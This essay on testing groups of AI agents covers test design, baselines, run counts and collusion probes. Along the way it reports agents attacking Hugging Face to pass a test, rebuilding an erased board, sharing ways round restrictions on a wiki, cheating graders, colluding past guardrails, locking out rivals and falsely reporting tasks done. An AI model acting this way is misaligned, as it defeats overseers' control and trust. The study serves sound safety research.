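A group of agents could behave badly because interaction changes its members, because the group itself acts as an agent, or because copies share a flaw that they would show even without interacting. Anderson proposes the first two as overlapping explanations of the Hugging Face attack. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that a list of group failures can't settle such questions, because it doesn't show which interaction rules and mixtures of agents are sufficient to produce those failures. Experiments that separate or replace the members could settle them.

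| Explanation | Run the agents without contact | Move a member out, with its history | Replace members one by one, keeping roles and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction changes the members | They behave well | It goes on misbehaving | The behaviour weakens until the others influence the newcomers |
| The group acts as an agent | They behave well | It behaves well again | The group keeps its aim, even if newcomers would reject it |
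| Copies share a flaw | They misbehave at the same rate | It goes on misbehaving | The behaviour continues with copies and stops with a sound model |

Shared tendencies among copies best explain the identical branch names, since the agents came online together and had little chance to influence one another. Vaid's cheating experiments are consistent with a change in the agents themselves, but that change seems to have stayed mostly within the conversation, since little of it carried over through their notes.

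Shen and colleagues' teams do not fit any of the three neatly. Anderson cites them to support treating a group as an agent less aligned than its members, but the teams had no aim beyond their assignments. The ethical constraint dropped out when the manager divided the work, as a detail might drop out of a summary. Before calling a group an agent, we would want evidence that it keeps pursuing a goal and adjusts when conditions change.

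The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to having an aim as a group, since they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased it. But copies with the same habits from training might have rebuilt it without the group having an aim of its own. Nobody has replaced the members of such a group one by one to see whether its aim survives.

What a developer should do depends on why the group is unsafe. If interaction has changed the agents, clearing their conversations helps, but if they share a flaw, the developer should retrain them or use a mixture of models. If the group has an aim of its own, replacing a few members would achieve little, and the developer would have to break up the roles and records that hold the group together.

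### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson also argues that groups of agents acting against their developers' wishes will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck working alone and recruit others. Within a group, an agent that picks up a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. When developers shut groups down, those that survive or re-form will tend to be the most persistent and covert.

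The recruiting step has some support, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly turned to others after getting stuck. But their goal was only to get a passing score, and there was no sign of this unambitious goal expanding as the group grew. Anderson accepts this and calls the evidence mixed.

A second group was no more ambitious than the first. Clark describes the discovery of 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their web-search task allowed them only to read the internet, but they found a way to write on it. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out.

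The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues also provide some evidence against the idea that ambitious goals spread more easily, since the idea of AI dominance spread on fewer models than the harmless ideas did. The last part of Anderson's argument moves from persistence to ambition, but an agent can be extremely persistent about something unambitious, such as one test score. Anderson expects the pressures to grow as models improve, because agents that can do most tasks alone will get stuck only on very ambitious ones. That is plausible, but developers will probably also keep setting tasks that happen to be impossible.

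The harm to Hugging Face was not small despite the narrow aim, so developers have reason to worry about such groups even if their goals stay narrow.

### Better members or harder tests

The most serious reply to the whole argument is that groups do fail, but because of flaws in their individual agents. If an agent behaved well whatever other agents sent it, the premise about unfamiliar inputs would lend the argument little support. On this view, developers should train better agents and test each one against harder inputs, including hostile and misleading messages from other agents.

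Much of the evidence supports this. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, and Mythos 5 did far better than older models at ending conflicts and sharing private facts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, even after seeing other agents' cheats accepted. In theory, a different kind of member could also help. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes an agent that ranks deference to people strictly above success at its task, and proves that it is corrigible in the single-agent off-switch game. Such an agent should ask the marketing manager even if it expected the other agent to launch, though the proof does not cover that case.

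Harder single-agent tests can also cover some group situations. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate, and did not tell the agent that any source might be unreliable. As the lying increased, Mythos 5's route choices stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The test measures a skill that matters in groups but requires running only one real agent.

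Assuming that members will keep improving would be risky, however. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* that researchers observe more deception and self-preservation as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning. In the conflict experiment, Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, but Anthropic notes that its strongest models often locked the other agents out before settling the conflict, and that more capable agents can take forceful action sooner.

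Better values also don't give an agent information it lacks. Each of the ten purchasing agents has done nothing wrong if it can't know what the others are ordering. A very careful agent might ask, but if every agent asked about everything it couldn't see, the team would get little done. Developers also can't improve agents that belong to someone else, as in a market where each agent has a different owner.

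Harder tests have to contain the right inputs, and a tester often can't know them before the agents interact. Scripted scouts follow a fixed plan, whereas the agents in the rewriting experiment escalated in response to one another. A tester could record the agents' messages and replay them to one agent at a time, but would have to run the group first. In the test with private facts, a single agent given all the facts scored close to 100% with every model, so a tester couldn't tell from that score alone that most of the groups would usually choose wrongly. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 as a single agent, and only the team runs showed that the gap between agent and team was as large as it had been with Opus 4.1.

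## What testing a whole system requires

A tester who wants to know how a group behaves has to run the group, and the result applies only to the system that ran. That system has seven parts:

- the models, and how many agents run on each;
- the roles, such as who plans, who acts and who reviews;
- the communication pattern, meaning which agents can send messages to which others;
- the memory, including what each agent can read and what remains after a run;
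- the tools;
- the permissions, such as access to accounts and limits on spending;
- the incentives, which include how the grader works, whether the agents compete for credit, and what they believe about both.

Beliefs belong on the list because OpenAI's agents spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had apparently never set up.

### How much the design matters

Changing one part of a system can greatly change the result. Hagag and colleagues tested 13 arrangements of agents in a web browser, on a desktop computer operated by clicks and keystrokes, and in a coding environment. Among other things, they varied the communication pattern. In a star, every message passes through a central orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and in a mesh, the agents communicate directly without an orchestrator. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that systems running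 on GPT-4o completed.

| | Browser | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% |

Of the three patterns, the star was the most dangerous in the browser but the least dangerous for code. In the browser, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks, and only the mesh completed fewer. On the desktop, all three patterns completed more harmful tasks than a single agent. The chain completed the most, at 15.9%, compared with 4.5% for the single agent.

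Hagag and colleagues suggest that the risk depends on how much of the original request each agent sees. Agents in a mesh all see the whole request and can each refuse it, and the browser mesh refused 78% of harmful requests before taking any action. The coding chain, where each agent saw only the previous agent's output, refused 8% before acting. They offer this explanation as a guess, since the settings also differ in other ways. They had expected the effects at least to point in the same direction in every setting.

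The number of specialists had a similarly uneven effect. Harmful completion in the browser was 38% with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four, while for code it fell steadily from 25.6% with two to 17.5% with four. The choice of model mattered at least as much. Splitting the browser work between two specialists raised harmful completion from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a Llama model, but Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at or below 7% in every browser arrangement.

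Memory had the weakest effect. The researchers compared agents that could see only their own notes with agents that could see everything the others had done. Sharing made one of six combinations of pattern and setting safer. The researchers give the number that became more vulnerable as four in one part of their summary and two in another, but all the changes were small. The attacker was a malicious user making a direct request, so the result doesn't cover an unsafe method spreading through shared memory over several runs.

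Ordinary performance tests can't replace these measurements. Across the browser arrangements, accuracy on harmless tasks stayed between 81% and 98%, while the completion rate for harmful tasks ranged from 3% to 38%. The study left out monitors and other dedicated safeguards, and adding them might change the ranking of the designs again.

### A baseline with the same resources

A group of agents may accomplish more than a single agent simply because it has more time and computing power. Anthropic ran into this problem when it compared two ways of searching for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to search. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the projects' core code.

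| | Independent agents | Coordinating group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 310,000 | 100,000 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. About half of its findings were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been looking. The group found flaws at a fairly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64, with about 32 of them in the core code, compared with 21 for the independent agents. That difference could easily be chance. Anthropic describes the two approaches as comparably efficient at finding flaws in the core code.

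This comparison is slightly unfair to the group because it counts tokens the group used elsewhere. The group's freedom to choose where to look may also be part of what makes coordination useful. To test this, Anthropic would have needed independent agents with the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens. Anthropic expects coordinated agents to outperform independent ones in future, since the agents in the group built their own tools and began to specialise.

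Tokens are only one of the resources to match. Anderson notes that agents attacking in parallel can do more before the defenders respond, and that one agent can tell another which kind of flaw to look for in its section. A group that uses as many tokens per flaw as separate agents could therefore still be more dangerous in a real attack. A test should record elapsed time as well as token use.

Safety tests need the same comparison. Suppose an agent working alone breaks a rule in 2% of runs. If 45 such agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them breaks it is

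1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 60%

A violation in 60% of runs with a connected group of 45 agents would not by itself be evidence that connecting them made things worse. The most useful baseline for testing that is the same number of agents with no way to reach one another, with their results pooled. Comparing the group with one agent that has the whole group's budget tests instead whether dividing the work was worthwhile or risky.

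### Memory, mixtures and planted difficulties

Most tests begin with an empty memory, so they miss problems that take time to develop. The customer-service agent that learned to give away refunds behaved well for about 50 rounds, and OpenAI's agents in July used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. A tester should run the system several times in a row, with new agents each time but the same memory, and then repeat the sequence with the memory wiped between runs. Comparing the two sequences shows the effect of the memory. Without the wiped runs, the tester could mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the agents.

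Tests should also vary the mixture of models, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. Mixed groups have other problems. For example, a strong model can learn to cheat from a weak one's examples. If a developer's agents will interact with other companies' agents, the test should include some of those companies' agents.

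Group size matters for the same reason. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and measured what share of their proposed code changes were merged into the shared program. That share fell as the groups grew, steeply for two of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. A test with ten agents would have made both models look much better at working together.

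A system that behaves well when everything works may behave differently when something goes wrong, so testers should deliberately introduce the kinds of problems that have caused trouble before. There is good evidence for including three: a task that no agent can complete, a grader with a flaw like the one in DeepMind's study, and an agent that lies.

OpenAI built a test around the first of these after the Hugging Face attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September announcement of that model, reports that the test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in the behaviour that started the incident, but the test compares individual models, and the July agents also had a board full of other agents' advice. A group version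 of the test would give the agents a place to write to one another and an honest way out, such as a person who reads reports that a task can't be done.

Planting a liar is more useful if the other agents have a fair chance of catching it. The four scouts in Anthropic's experiment gave overlapping reports, so a lie would eventually contradict a truthful report. Anthropic compared the listening agent with two simple rules. The first gave every scout equal weight, and the second ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. An agent that does no better than the first rule has failed to use evidence it had. If even the second rule does badly, the test is too hard to reveal much about the agent.

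For each planted difficulty, testers also need a matched run without it, since the agents may misbehave anyway. Capable models sometimes recognise a test, so testers should vary the difficulties and, where possible, take them from real failures.

### Measuring the group and linking its records

Some multi-agent tests still measure one agent at a time. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (Mehrabi, Kumarage and colleagues, 2025) describes an early framework, built at Amazon, with a simulated society of 100 agents. A language model writes a difficult scenario for one or more of them, another model decides whose turn it is, and a panel of judges scores each agent's reasoning and actions. The first model uses the scores to write harder scenarios. The main results are the share of agents that behaved unsafely and the share of scenarios in which at least one did.

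Neither measure would catch the ten purchasing agents that together spent £9,000 without approval, because each one would score well. The tester has to measure the total spent, the price buyers paid, or the loss to the shared objective, which Colosseum measures as regret. Someone must choose these quantities before the run, because afterwards it is too easy to find some total that looks bad.

A single group measure can also mislead. In the game experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their proposed changes, but they avoided conflict by hardly working together, so the completion rate alone would have overstated their coordination. Anthropic found this by also measuring how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and completed most of its changes. All the models produced bad games, so the coordination figures are weak evidence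 of whether a team produced anything worth having.

To explain a group outcome, the tester needs to know which agent read what, and when. Separate logs for each agent make this difficult. A linked log gives every agent a verified identity, timestamps all events from one clock, and records each message or file with its author, version and readers. The tester could then trace the note about missing receipts from Monday's agent to the twelve claims on Tuesday. The agents must not be able to edit the log, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their records.

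In a test environment, testers can also check whether communication caused the harm, which is rarely possible after a real incident. A tester who saves the state of the whole system just before a message arrives can rerun events without that message. Agents don't make the same choice every time, so the tester has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often the harm occurs.

### How many runs are enough

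The number of agents in a test can give a false impression of how much evidence it provides. Agents in one run read the same store and react to one another, so their outcomes are correlated. If a run has n agents and the correlation between the outcomes of any two is ρ, the run contains about as much information about average behaviour as this number of independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 agents and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 100 / 50.5, or about 2. The table shows the effective number for different ways of using 100 agents.

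| Design | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 100 agents | 9 | 2 |
| 5 runs of 20 agents | 34 | 10 |
| 20 runs of 5 agents | 71 | 33 |
| 100 agents run alone | 100 | 100 |

In DeepMind's run, 14 of 100 agents cheated. If they had acted independently, the margin of error on that 14% would be about 7 percentage points. If the correlation between agents' behaviour (ρ) were 0.5, the margin would be about 48 points, leaving the usual share of cheats almost unknown. One run isn't enough to calculate ρ, which depends on how much that share varies from run to run. Splitting the agents into twenty groups of five would give better statistics, but it would test a different system.

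For most purposes the run is therefore the unit to count. Suppose a system completes n runs without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 runs, p is 4.9%. The bound is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A company that ran its system 1,000 times a day after 60 clean tests could still see almost 50 failures a day without contradicting the tests. Each run of Anthropic's vulnerability group used 27 million tokens, so 60 runs on that scale would use 1.6 billion.

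Comparing two designs takes even more runs. A tester needs about 430 runs of each design to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. Many experiments on groups of agents have had 10 or 20 runs per condition, which is enough to detect a very large effect but not a moderate one.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. They aren't if agents in one run can find files from another, as happened in AISI's tests. Where memory is meant to persist across runs, each sequence of runs counts as one unit, so a test of six sequences with ten runs each has a sample size of six. Repeating one scenario 60 times gives a bound only for that scenario.

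In September, Angelo (2026) reported in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that the company Emergence AI had run eight simulations of how leading models handle cyber-security threats, and that the agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. Eight simulations can show that this is possible, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it happens. If the agents had done it in four of the eight, the plausible range for the underlying rate would be about 16% to 84%. Establishing whether the agents colluded would also require a comparison with agents that couldn't interact.

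### Letting people try to break live agents

A planned test covers only the failures that somebody thought of, but inviting people to attack a running system can reveal others. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to attack six agents (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, lasting memory and access to a chat server that it shared with people and, in some cases, other agents. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

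The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it reset its whole email set-up. This cut off its own access, and the agent did not properly check that the secret was gone.

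In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A tester who relied on the agents' reports would have recorded these tasks as successes, so a whole-system test has to examine the files, accounts and servers directly.

The study tested whether failures could occur, which one example is enough to show. It did not measure how common they were, so the ten breaches should not be read as a rate. The agents were also easier to attack than they should have been, because the researchers deliberately ignored the software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent.

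The study is weaker evidence about emergent coordination than its setting might suggest. People started most of the agents' actions. Even when told to be autonomous, the agents rarely used the features for acting on their own initiative and usually asked for more detailed instructions. An open-ended test for joint strategies would need more persistent agents, a task that gives them some reason to work together, and probably more than two weeks.

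### Detecting collusion inside the models

Even complete logs may not reveal collusion if the agents communicate in a code. Rose and colleagues tried to detect it from activations, the patterns of numbers inside a model as it processes text. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* explains that the researchers train a probe, a simple program that learns to tell the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. They then combine the results for the whole group, for example by checking whether some agents stand out from the rest.

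One of their scenarios is a blackjack game in which an agent counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The two agents invent a new code before each game. A language model that read the conversation couldn't reliably tell collusive games from normal ones. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, including the honest ones.

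The probes did far better, although the researchers had trained them on a very different kind of interaction. The best method for each of four families of open-weight models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive game gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing would give 0.5. The probes also worked, without retraining, on other new scenarios, including committee votes and sabotaged code reviews, but less reliably.

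Even with such a high score, most of a probe's alarms could be false if collusion is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is collusive, and a probe flags 99% of collusive runs and 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 runs, it would flag 99 of the 100 collusive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The probe could still be valuable for choosing which runs a person should read.

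The method requires access to the models' activations. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone running an open-weight model, but a company that rents a model normally doesn't. In a market where every agent has a different owner, nobody would have the activations of the whole group. The researchers also wrote the collusion into their scenarios, so it is unclear how well the probes would recognise agents that drift into it, or that break a rule together because each saw the others do it. Without further evidence, I'd treat a clean probe result as grounds for somewhat more confidence that a group is honest, but never as proof.

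### What developers and governments test now

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that these cards contained almost no tests of groups of agents. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent ability in the card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists multi-agent orchestration in that card as a capability, so that test measures how well the model manages other agents rather than whether the group stays safe.

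The claim was already becoming out of date a week later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 3 September, has a section of about two pages on unintended communication between agents, part of which covers how the model engages with messages from outside agents. Anthropic has apparently followed, judging by a review of its November system card. The review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), discusses one of the card's alignment sections under the heading "The Anti-Swarm" and another on impossible tasks.

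So the summer's incidents have had some influence on what developers test, and on at least one overall judgement of risk. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber-security tests. But testing how one model responds to a stranger's message covers only a small part of the list at the start of this section, and would not show what a thousand copies do with a shared store over several days.

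Governments are at a similar stage. The UK's AISI tests individual models before or around their release, and the GPT-6 Astra card includes AISI's results on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model. Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST announced an AI agent initiative in February 2026 that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. Reliable agent identities would make linked logs much easier to build.

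The Australian government has published more specific guidance in a 2025 report by Reid and colleagues. They recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to situations where a failure would do more harm. At each stage, the organisation should compare the results with suitable baselines, have people try to break the system, and check the simulations against data from real use. They emphasise validity, including whether a test measures what it is supposed to and whether its results hold outside the test. The advice is sensible but applies only where one organisation controls every agent.

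Their August 2026 report extends the analysis to agents with different owners. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by how much common governance the agents have:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who could test the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations under agreed rules | The members together, if the rules provide for it |
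| Open | No central authority | Nobody |

The last column is an inference from their account of who can act in each tier. They warn that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it lists multi-agent evaluation among the methods that researchers and standards bodies still have to develop. An organisation that followed the guidance carefully would know which risks to look for but would have to design most of the tests itself.

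### Too many combinations to test

Nobody can test every possible system. If each of the seven parts had only three options, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 designs. At 60 runs each, testing them all would take more than 131,000 runs, and adding planted difficulties or different sizes would require even more. If each agent in a team of ten could run on any of six models, there would be over 60 million ways to assign the models.

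Testers in other fields often deal with this by covering every pair of options instead of every full combination. With seven parts and three options for each, 15 well-chosen designs can include every pair, such as a chain with shared memory, at least once. At 60 runs per design, that is 900 runs. The method works well when most failures depend on one or two settings. Hagag and colleagues found that the effect of a communication pattern changed with both the task and the model, which suggests that failures in groups often depend on more than two.

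Testers can also save effort by having a program search for scenarios that make the agents fail, as the one at Amazon did, instead of covering the possibilities evenly. But the failure rate they measure then depends heavily on the search method. When Mehrabi and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to write the scenarios, Claude 3.7 agents behaved unsafely 17% of the time with one method and 65% with another. A tester who had used only the first method would have thought the model fairly safe. Such a search can find failures efficiently, but its failure rate doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

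No set of tests could certify a model for use in every possible group of agents, but developers of a particular product only have to test the system they intend to run and the changes they are likely to make. Hagag and colleagues recommend this, and warn against assuming that adding an agent or dividing a role leaves security unchanged. Test results no longer apply once the system changes. Switching to a new release of the underlying model is a large change, as the differences between successive Claude models in Vending-Bench showed.

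Firm limits reduce the number of cases that need testing. If the payment software enforces a total for the whole account, no arrangement of agents can exceed it, so the developer can test the limit instead of every group of agents that might reach it. The same is true of a store that agents can read but not write. Developers can set such limits on money, network access and permissions, but not on the quality of a medical recommendation or the independence of two reviewers. Repeated runs of the whole system are most worthwhile for testing qualities like these.

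The objection is much stronger in open environments, where a developer can't list the agents its own will meet, let alone run them all together. The developer can test its agent against a range of unfamiliar agents, including dishonest ones, and then release it in stages, with limits on what it can do, while people monitor its behavior. Part of the testing therefore takes place in public, on other people's systems.
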